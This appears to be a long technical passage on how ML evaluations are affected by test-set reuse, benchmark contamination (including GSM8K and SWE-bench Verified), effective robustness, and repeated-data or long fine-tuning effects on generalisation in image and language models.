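| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
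| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

On CIFAR-10 the fall in z is nearly constant, although the drop in points varies fourfold. By this measure the best models are no more robust than the older ones, but they also don't show the growing loss that years of tuning to one test set would produce. On ImageNet the fall is slightly larger for the better models, which could reflect a small effect of reusing the test set. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

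They suggest two reasons reusing the test set may have done so little harm. Researchers mostly build on a new method only if it clearly improves the score, so each evaluation gives them little information about the particular test images. The models may also be so similar that choosing between them offers few ways to fit the test set, and the convolutional networks did make many of the same errors on CIFAR-10.

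### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this regularity holds. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on held-out data from the training source and on data from a second source. After converting the accuracies to z, they often found an almost straight line:

z on the second source = u × z on the training source + v

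For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on another rebuilt version of it, the line relating scores on the original and new test sets accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Models stayed on the line when their size, regularization or amount of training data from the same source changed, though their scores moved along it.

The line gives a fairer way to compare models than the raw drop. Effective robustness is the distance of a model from it:

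effective robustness = accuracy on the second source − accuracy that the line predicts

Suppose the line for CIFAR-10 has u = 1 and v = −0.45, roughly as in the table. A model with 90% accuracy on the original test set has a z of 1.28, so the line predicts a z of 0.83, or 80% accuracy, on the rebuilt set. If it scores 84% instead, its effective robustness is 4 points. A model with 98% on the original set and 94% on the rebuilt one has a smaller drop, but it lies almost exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is close to zero.

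A model below the line probably relies more than the other models on patterns that hold only in the training source. If all the models rely on such a pattern, though, the whole line is lower and their effective robustness doesn't reflect the problem.

For some second sources, models' scores on the two sources don't fall along a line. In one collection, models look for tumours in tissue samples, and the second source is a hospital whose samples weren't in the training data. Models with about 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently, and some models may have relied on such incidental cues much more than others. For animal photographs from new camera locations, a line explained only 54% of the variation in scores among models trained from scratch.

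Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when to expect a line. Suppose that the examples of two classes form clouds around the points μ and −μ in d dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ. The second source multiplies μ by α, moves it by a distance β in a random direction, and multiplies the noise by γ. Then for any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

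|z_new − (α/γ) z_old| ≤ (β / γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The right side shrinks as d grows, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses. Multiplying by α and γ then affects all classifiers alike.

The proof requires noise of equal strength in all directions, which real pictures don't have. Adding such noise hides the variation in directions where pictures normally vary little, so it should do most harm to the models that use those directions. When Miller and colleagues added it to CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they shaped the noise to vary in the same way as the pictures.

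### New problems for language models

Rebuilding a test is more urgent for language models because their training data and many tests both come from the web. GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, has been public since 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a private counterpart, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

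Writers looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that required the same number of steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers differed. The 1,205 problems in the final set also match GSM8K in the size of their answers.

The team checked in several ways that the new problems were no harder. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. This second check is rather weak because, with so few people, the difference has a standard error of about 0.4 problems if you treat the two sets of results as independent, so the new problems could still be several percent harder. The team also tested GPT-2,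 which is too old to have trained on GSM8K, but its largest version solved less than 1% of either set.

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models with two prompts. The main prompt contained five solved problems from GSM8K's training set, and the other contained problems from elsewhere. The table shows a selection of the results, with a minus sign where a model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with other prompt |
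|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

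The differences between models matter more than the average drop. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost the same score on the old problems, but only the Llama model's score fell much on the new ones. If harder problems were the only cause, both scores should have fallen somewhat.

Results for individual models are less reliable. At around 75% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the results also depend on the prompt. With the main prompt, 17 of the 63 models had a drop of more than 1.96 standard errors. With the other prompt, 12 did, and only five models were in both groups. Chance alone would produce one or two such drops per prompt, so some models clearly do better on GSM8K than on equivalent problems, but it is often uncertain which. The published p-values are labelled two-tailed but match a one-tailed test, so they overstate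 the significance of the drops. DeepSeek's model scored 76.0% on GSM8K with the other prompt but only 18.7% with the main one, probably because the automatic scoring failed to recognise many of its answers.

Even the models with large drops had learned a lot of arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### Old problems with new numbers

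Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered existing problems instead. They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. In other variants, they added one or two steps to the problems, or a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
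|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names left most scores near the original, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues take the drops as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They also mention leaked test questions as a possible cause.

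They also point to the spread between versions, which exceeded 12 points between the best and worst results for Gemma 2 9B, but chance alone should produce a spread like this on 100-question tests. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically differ by 18. Every model in their main results varied less between versions than such a calculation predicts. The spread is therefore evidence that the models sometimes make mistakes, but not that their reasoning is fragile.

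The average drops also have a statistical problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared the 50 new scores with it, although it comes from only 100 questions. They acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under a different test, which Ivanova and colleagues proposed in 2025. One could also treat the original questions as another version, whose score should vary as much as the other 50 do. By that standard, the drop is 3.3 standard deviations for Phi-2 and 2.6 for Gemma, but only 1.7 for Phi-3.5-mini. All the models also answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happen to contain easy numbers, many models will show a drop for the same reason.

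More answers in the new versions have three digits, and fewer have one or two. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Arithmetic is therefore probably not the main cause, although small errors add up over several steps.

The irrelevant clause had a far larger effect, too large to be sampling error. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed, so a model can learn to use them all. This habit would help on every ordinary GSM8K question, so the error looks like overfitting to the distribution. But some of the clauses could also mislead people. One question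 asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves", and a pupil might well subtract them. Human scores on the same questions would show how much of the drop is specific to the models.

These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. The strongest models scored only slightly lower when just the names and numbers changed, so the larger drops among small models are a poor guide to how current models would score.

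### Leaked items, narrow skill or harder items

Each possible cause of a drop requires a different comparison. To measure the effect of leaked items, researchers can train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training data includes the test items. If the copy trained on the items scores higher on them but no higher on new ones, the difference is due to the leak. Researchers outside a large company can't do this with its models, so they look for indirect signs.

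To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test questions, using the average log-probability per character. Across models, this likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in score on GSM1k (p = 0.03), which suggests that some models had partly memorised the test. But there were large exceptions, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B, which had the lowest and highest likelihoods yet similar drops. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, although their developers reported that the training data included a few GSM8K questions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops despite a rather low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training of its reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, passed on information about GSM8K's solutions but not its questions.

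Developers can also overfit to a test without a leak, by collecting training data that resemble it or by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on it. This leaves the model with a narrow skill. If the model then scores lower on a rebuilt test, it is hard to tell whether the cause is that narrow skill or a harder test.

Testing a model or person with no special preparation for either set can help show whether the rebuilt set is harder. CIFAR-10's ten classes also occur in ImageNet, so Miller and colleagues took networks trained only on ImageNet and tested them on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets without further training. These networks were less accurate on the rebuilt set, but the drop was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from training on CIFAR-10 in particular, and the rest from pictures that are harder for current networks generally.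 The rebuilt set's pictures don't seem to be harder for people, since Recht and colleagues found that human accuracy was about the same on both sets.

Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets of varying difficulty from the same pool of Flickr pictures, and checked that the labels in each were correct. The sets differed in how many online workers had agreed that a picture showed its class.

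| Average share of workers who selected the picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of the selection rule can thus move the score by 14 points. The first set may have been harder than the original, although the original pictures' average share of 71% suggests it should have been about as easy. Each share is a noisy estimate from as few as ten workers, and the candidate pool contained many poor pictures, so some of them would have reached a high share by luck.

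Training one model on each source would separate narrow skill from difficulty more cleanly. In the earlier example, a model trained on the old news sites scored 93% on the original test set and 85% on the rebuilt one. Suppose a second model, trained on articles from the new source, scores 84% on the original set and 90% on the rebuilt one. If each model gains h points on its own source and the rebuilt test is k points harder for both, then h + k = 8 and h − k = 6. This gives h = 7 and k = 1, so 7 points of the first model's 8-point drop come from narrow skill and 1 from difficulty. The calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which is roughly true only when the scores are not too close to 100%.

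### Known fixes and faulty tests

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how leaked items and flawed scoring can combine. It contains 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a problem and the code from before a human programmer fixed it, and must write its own fix. The model passes if the fixed code satisfies a set of hidden tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on this test set. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 by having experts remove bad tasks from an older one. For a new audit, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of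 the original fix that a correct solution need not share, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. The remaining flawed tasks had other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much their answers revealed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human-written fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID. GPT-5 was given the original fix and could have leaked parts of it in its questions,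 so OpenAI had a second judge check for this in the strongest cases.

A faulty test gives an advantage to a model that remembers the original fix. In one task, the tests require a new function called get_annotation, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A programmer who solves the problem with a function of any other name fails, while a model that has seen the project's later code may pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled when the project had introduced the option that the tests required.

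Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, but exposure may have raised the score by more or less than that. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the required names from the style of the code, and exposure may also have helped it with tasks whose tests were sound. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks had leaked. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

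OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. But its tasks are different, so scores on it can't be used to measure how much the old scores were inflated. To find that out, researchers would have to repair the faulty tests and then compare models' scores on the original tasks and on altered copies, for example with different function names and bug descriptions, much as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with word problems.

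### Drops and training time

If too much training causes overfitting to the distribution, a single model's score on the familiar test should hold steady or rise as training goes on, while its score on the rebuilt test falls. GSM1k and the SWE-bench audit can't show this because they examine finished models, which differ in size, data and much else besides length of training.

The size of the drop can even be misleading about how overfitting changes during training. If a CIFAR-10 network stays on the line as it trains, it would lose about 12 points on the rebuilt test set when its original score is 85.6%, and about 6 when that score reaches 95.9%. Someone who looked only at the drop would wrongly conclude that the network was overfitted early on and that more training fixed it.

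Effective robustness avoids this mistake, and Miller and colleagues tracked it by testing their CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch. The networks stayed on the same line throughout training (R² = 0.99). The line also held throughout training for several other second sources, including the satellite images. In these experiments, stopping early lowered accuracy on both sources without improving effective robustness. This is good evidence against hidden harm from ordinary training from scratch, but it does not cover training far beyond the usual length.

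Fine-tuning may be different. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 altered problems, each with one added clause, made from templates that were not in the test. The model then did slightly better on other problems with one added clause, but worse on problems with two. Miller and colleagues mention a parallel study in which pretrained image models became more accurate during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness.

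## Repeated passes over the same data and long fine-tuning

Developers sometimes train a model for much longer than usual, or fine-tune a pretrained model with many passes over a small data set. With each pass, the training loss falls closer to zero. The held-out loss falls at first and then often rises, although held-out accuracy may hold steady or improve. Accuracy on data from a different distribution can rise or fall.

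### Rising loss with steady accuracy

The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A wrong answer has a loss of 2.3 if p is 0.1 and 4.6 if p is 0.01, but either is just one error when measuring accuracy. The table tracks the hypothetical news model on 1,000 held-out articles. For simplicity, all its right answers have one value of p and all its wrong answers have another.

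| | After 3 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900, with p = 0.9 | 910, with p = 0.99 |
| Wrong answers | 100, with p = 0.1 | 90, with p = 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Average loss | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The model sorts ten more articles correctly, but its average loss rises by 30% because it is more confident in its remaining errors.

A model can keep growing more confident after it classifies every training example correctly. With two classes, a network calculates a score s for the correct class and gives that class probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Doubling every score changes none of the answers, but it moves a p of 0.9 to 0.988 and a p of 0.1 to 0.012. Once every training example is right, larger scores always lower the training loss, so gradient steps keep moving the weights towards larger scores. On held-out data, scaling up the scores also raises the loss on every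 example the model gets wrong.

Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, looked at which held-out examples cause the rise in held-out loss. They trained simple networks on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The loss kept falling for the great majority of held-out pictures but rose to extreme values for a small minority, which were mostly the same pictures throughout training. Some weights grew at about the time the loss rose. In the larger networks, held-out accuracy often rose along with the loss, but in the smallest networks it fell. They left out weight decay and similar safeguards against overfitting as far as possible, which probably made the effect stronger.

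Early stopping based on loss would therefore have ended the news model's training while its accuracy was still improving. If its accuracies on the original and rebuilt test sets also stayed on one line, its accuracy on the rebuilt set would have risen slightly too. The overconfidence still matters if someone relies on the probabilities, for example to send doubtful articles to a human editor. Dividing all the model's output scores (logits) by a constant chosen on validation data can reduce the overconfidence without changing any answers.

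### How many passes are nearly as good as new text

Developers increasingly repeat their pretraining data because their demand for text is growing faster than the supply. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion weights, repeating the whole training set and reshuffling it after each epoch. A model with 8.7 billion weights trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once.

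They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the equivalent amount of new data is

U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Their estimate of R* was about 15, which gives these values:

| Passes | Equivalent passes over new data | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
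| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 |
| 44 | 15.1 | 0.33 |

The formula limits the value of any number of passes to the equivalent of 16 passes over new data. Under the formula, further passes also never do harm, but in runs with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula predicts much too low a loss for such runs.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model size, the researchers trained models once on different amounts of new text, then used the results to find how much new text would give the same loss as a repeated run. Suppose a model goes through a billion tokens four times and ends with the same loss as a model trained once on 3.1 billion. The three billion repeated tokens then lowered the loss as much as 2.1 billion new ones would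 have, so each was worth 0.7 of a new token.

A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to a half after roughly

2.7 × (training tokens / weights)^0.24

passes, where the training tokens include repeats. That is about five passes for 20 tokens per weight and about ten for 300. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues would put the halfway point at 25 passes. Chai and Xiong argue that inferring these values from a fitted formula is unreliable, because where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in data. But their main models had at most 361 million weights, and they used a different optimizer and text, so some of the disagreement may come from the training set-up.

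Their results also suggest why earlier studies disagreed on whether large models tolerate repetition. Compared with training on the same amount of new text, the extra loss in bits per byte was about

0.0203 × (extra passes × weights / unique tokens)^1.07

With 300 million weights and four passes, this gives 0.003 for 6 billion unique tokens but 0.031 for 600 million. If the data set stays the same size, a larger model has less text per weight and should make fewer passes. In one set of experiments, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for 127 million weights to 4 for 2 billion. If the data grow along with the model, the best number hardly changes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from theory and experiments. This is evidence against using one fixed value of R* for all data sets.

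The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong replayed parts of the data consecutively instead of spreading the repeats across training, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the model trained on every text equally often.

### A small part repeated many times

Repeating a small part of the data does more damage than repeating all of it. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), models saw 90% of their training tokens only once, while the other 10% came from a small set of text repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million weights perform about as badly as one with 400 million. Such repetition can happen by accident, since web text contains many copies that developers fail to remove, and a model sees a document with 100 copies 100 times in a single epoch.

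Both fewer repeats of a larger set and many more repeats of a tiny one did less damage. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the worst case occurs when the model can memorise the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so. A model with 800 million weights has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated text perfectly and predicts everything else as badly as the smaller one, its average training loss is

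0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so the training loss improves even though the model has become worse on all text except the repeated text. The damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

Some abilities suffered more than the average loss suggests. The team tested copying by giving the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times in a row. When only 3% of training tokens were repeats, some models copied no better than models a third of their size, although their general test loss was no worse than that of models 15% smaller. When repeats made up at least half of the training tokens, loss on Python code also worsened more than loss on ordinary text, a sign of overfitting to the training distribution, although the measurements were noisy.

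Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that even two passes could noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of weights, but they assumed such a model would train on only 100 billion tokens. With so little text per weight, Chai and Xiong's formula would also predict more harm from repetition.

### Loss that rises and then falls again

A rising held-out loss doesn't always mean that training has passed its best point. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, the test loss of some of Hernandez and colleagues' models fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) had already described it in image classifiers, where it was clearest when some of the training labels were wrong.

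In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues studied a similar effect in networks small enough to inspect. The networks had to compress lists of 10,000 features, nearly all of them zero, into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct the lists. A network trained on few examples stored each one as a corner of a regular polygon, while a network trained on many stored about five of the features and largely ignored the rest. Test loss was highest at intermediate amounts of data, so adding examples could raise the loss before lowering it.

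Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but at different data set sizes and with a much higher peak in test loss. Nobody could identify why the results differed. In further tests, the networks switched to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. Jermyn also repeated one item five times in a set of 30,000, and it replaced one of the five features the network would normally have stored. This is a small-scale version of the competition for capacity that Hernandez and colleagues suspect in language models, but nobody has established that large models work the same way.

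The delay is more extreme in grokking, where a model generalises long after it has memorised its training set. Power, Burda and colleagues described this in *Grokking* (2022), using small transformers trained on arithmetic tasks. On division modulo 97, one network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do the same on held-out examples. Weight decay made generalisation much faster. LeDoux's experiments with modular addition use the same kind of task.

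These tasks have an exact rule that covers every example, and the held-out examples come from the same source. In ordinary text, much of what a model memorises follows no such rule, so there may be no general rule for it to learn later. Developers also can't predict from the shape of the curve whether a rising loss will fall again.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues found that pretrained image classifiers can start fine-tuning with more effective robustness than models trained from scratch. This advantage was largest partway through fine-tuning and had mostly disappeared by the time the models converged.

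A model can lose effective robustness while getting better on shifted data. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 85% to 95% on the familiar test and from 78% to 88% on the shifted test. Models with those familiar-test scores should reach 72% and 88% on the shifted test, according to the line used earlier for CIFAR-10. Effective robustness therefore falls from 6 points to zero, though the fine-tuned model is better on both kinds of data. Stopping early would keep the robustness but lose 10 points of accuracy on both tests.

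In other cases, fine-tuning leads to lower accuracy on shifted data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning all the weights with training only a new last layer. On average over ten data sets, full fine-tuning gave 2% higher accuracy on familiar data but 7% lower accuracy on shifted data.

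Their explanation is easiest to see in a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. A matrix B turns the input x into features Bx, and the last layer v turns these into the output v · Bx. One gradient step on a squared error changes B by

−η × (output − target) × v xᵀ

This change has no effect on the features of inputs perpendicular to x. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like those in the new data but not those of very different inputs. The last layer adapts to the changed features and then fits the unchanged ones badly. The damage is greatest when v starts with random values, because the large initial errors change B a lot. Training the last layer first and then all the weights gave 1% higher accuracy than ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar data and 10% higher on shifted data. So the length of fine-tuning isn't the only thing that matters, since a bad start can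 distort the features early on.

Models with similar scores on a held-out set can differ widely on other data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out pairs, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The experiment didn't vary the number of passes over the data, so it doesn't show that long fine-tuning causes the problem. If long fine-tuning does cause it, the ordinary held-out score might well not reveal it.

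### Many passes over a few worked solutions

Some recent fine-tuning results favour repetition more strongly than any results from pretraining. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on solutions with long written-out reasoning. Every run in the table had 51,200 gradient steps, with one example per step. The scores are averages over two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

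| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 32 passes over 1,600 examples as after one pass over 51,200. Its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially over the repeated passes. On a test of general knowledge, repetition appeared to cause less forgetting than a single pass over more data.

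Kopiczko and colleagues recommend adding passes until the model predicts nearly every token of its training solutions correctly. They say the gains level off at that point, but this is true only of Olmo3-7B. The smallest model's score was already past its peak at 16 passes, when the model reached 99.9% token accuracy, and the score fell by more than half between 8 and 128 passes.

Part of the benefit comes from learning to finish answers. Models trained for one pass completed only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. If the 24% also applies to the Olmo model trained for one pass on 51,200 examples, about 70% of its finished answers were correct, compared with about 44% after 32 passes. This suggests that much of the gain came from completing more answers, though the one-pass model didn't necessarily reason better, since it probably finished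 mainly the easier problems. Learning to finish would also explain why training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, because both contain examples of how to bring a long argument to an end.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. With the same batch size and number of steps, the model scored 61.7% on a competition test after eight passes over 2,500 mathematics solutions, and 48.0% after one pass over 20,000. Training on the repeated set also led to higher scores on coding (51.7% against 45.4%) and science questions (59.9% against 46.8%), which the training data did not cover. Fresh examples still helped, as eight passes over all 20,000 solutions, with eight times as many examples per step, gave the best results on nearly every test.

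Ren and colleagues also found that scores outside mathematics often fell early in fine-tuning and recovered later, in many cases to above their starting level. Answers became very long while scores were down, then shortened again. Someone who tested the model after one pass could therefore conclude that fine-tuning had narrowed its abilities, when the fine-tuning had only been too short.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

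Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the two methods prepare a model for changed rules.

The experiments used a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For navigation, the training answers used compass directions and the test required "left" and "right". The prompt stated the rules each time. The model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, had some supervised fine-tuning before the comparison began. The table shows its results under the changed rules, as a success rate for the card game and as the share of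 correct steps for navigation.

| Task | Start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be explained by worse navigation alone. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced this kind of collapse and traced it to the prompts. In one task, the puzzle Sokoban, the model has to push boxes to marked places. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right, while some test prompts asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead. The team then built a version that asked for numbers but accepted only the old words. Fine-tuned models did almost as well on this version as on the original task, so they could still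 solve the puzzle but ignored the new instruction.

If an instruction is the same in every training example, a model can ignore it without raising the loss. When Lin and colleagues gave the moves four random names in each example and explained them in the prompt, the models handled new names much better and still did well on the original task. Harder puzzles also required training on written-out reasoning.

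A fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Chu and colleagues also used a single rule in reinforcement learning. The other part may be that reinforcement learning changes the model less than supervised fine-tuning does. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in 1,000 attempts, so reinforcement learning rarely trains on it. Supervised fine-tuning can present the same answer in every epoch, and low-probability examples change the weights most. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which models stayed closer to their starting point under reinforcement learning, but in their own tests, keeping the supervised model close to its starting point helped less than varying the prompts.

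Comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can also use different amounts of data for each method. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems initially used one answer per problem, and the resulting models generalised less well. Training them on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total, closed the rest. With answers from two models in the right proportions, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning.

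This differs from the repetition in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments because the model saw the same problem several times, with a new solution each time. Hou and colleagues found that larger sets contained more of the rarer solution methods, and that their models used these methods more often on other tasks.

The result doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, since 90% of the best training set came from a model trained with it, as did the written-out reasoning in Lin and colleagues' data. The scores may also partly measure answer format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the supervised model trained on another model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below guessing, probably because it had stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring program could recognise. This test alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the supervised model's average over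 twelve tests and the reinforcement-learning model's.

### When further passes help or harm

Further passes are most likely to help when the model hasn't yet learned something it also needs on other data, such as how to finish a long solution. They are most likely to do harm when the model has nothing left to learn but the details of the examples, or when the data contain a pattern that is fixed in training but will change in use. The same number of passes can help or harm, depending on the training settings and the data.

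Ren and colleagues tested different learning rates over 16 training passes instead of 8. When the rate decreased during training, scores stayed stable or kept improving. With a constant rate, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. With a constant rate twice as high, most scores fell, including those on mathematics, and the answers became longer again.

Repeating examples in varied form can reduce the harm. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), a study of models that predict forces between atoms, networks trained for 100 epochs on 1% of the data improved steadily at first and then fell behind the trend. Data augmentation restored the trend. Chai and Xiong varied repeated text by splitting its words into different tokens, but this helped only when the text was repeated many times.

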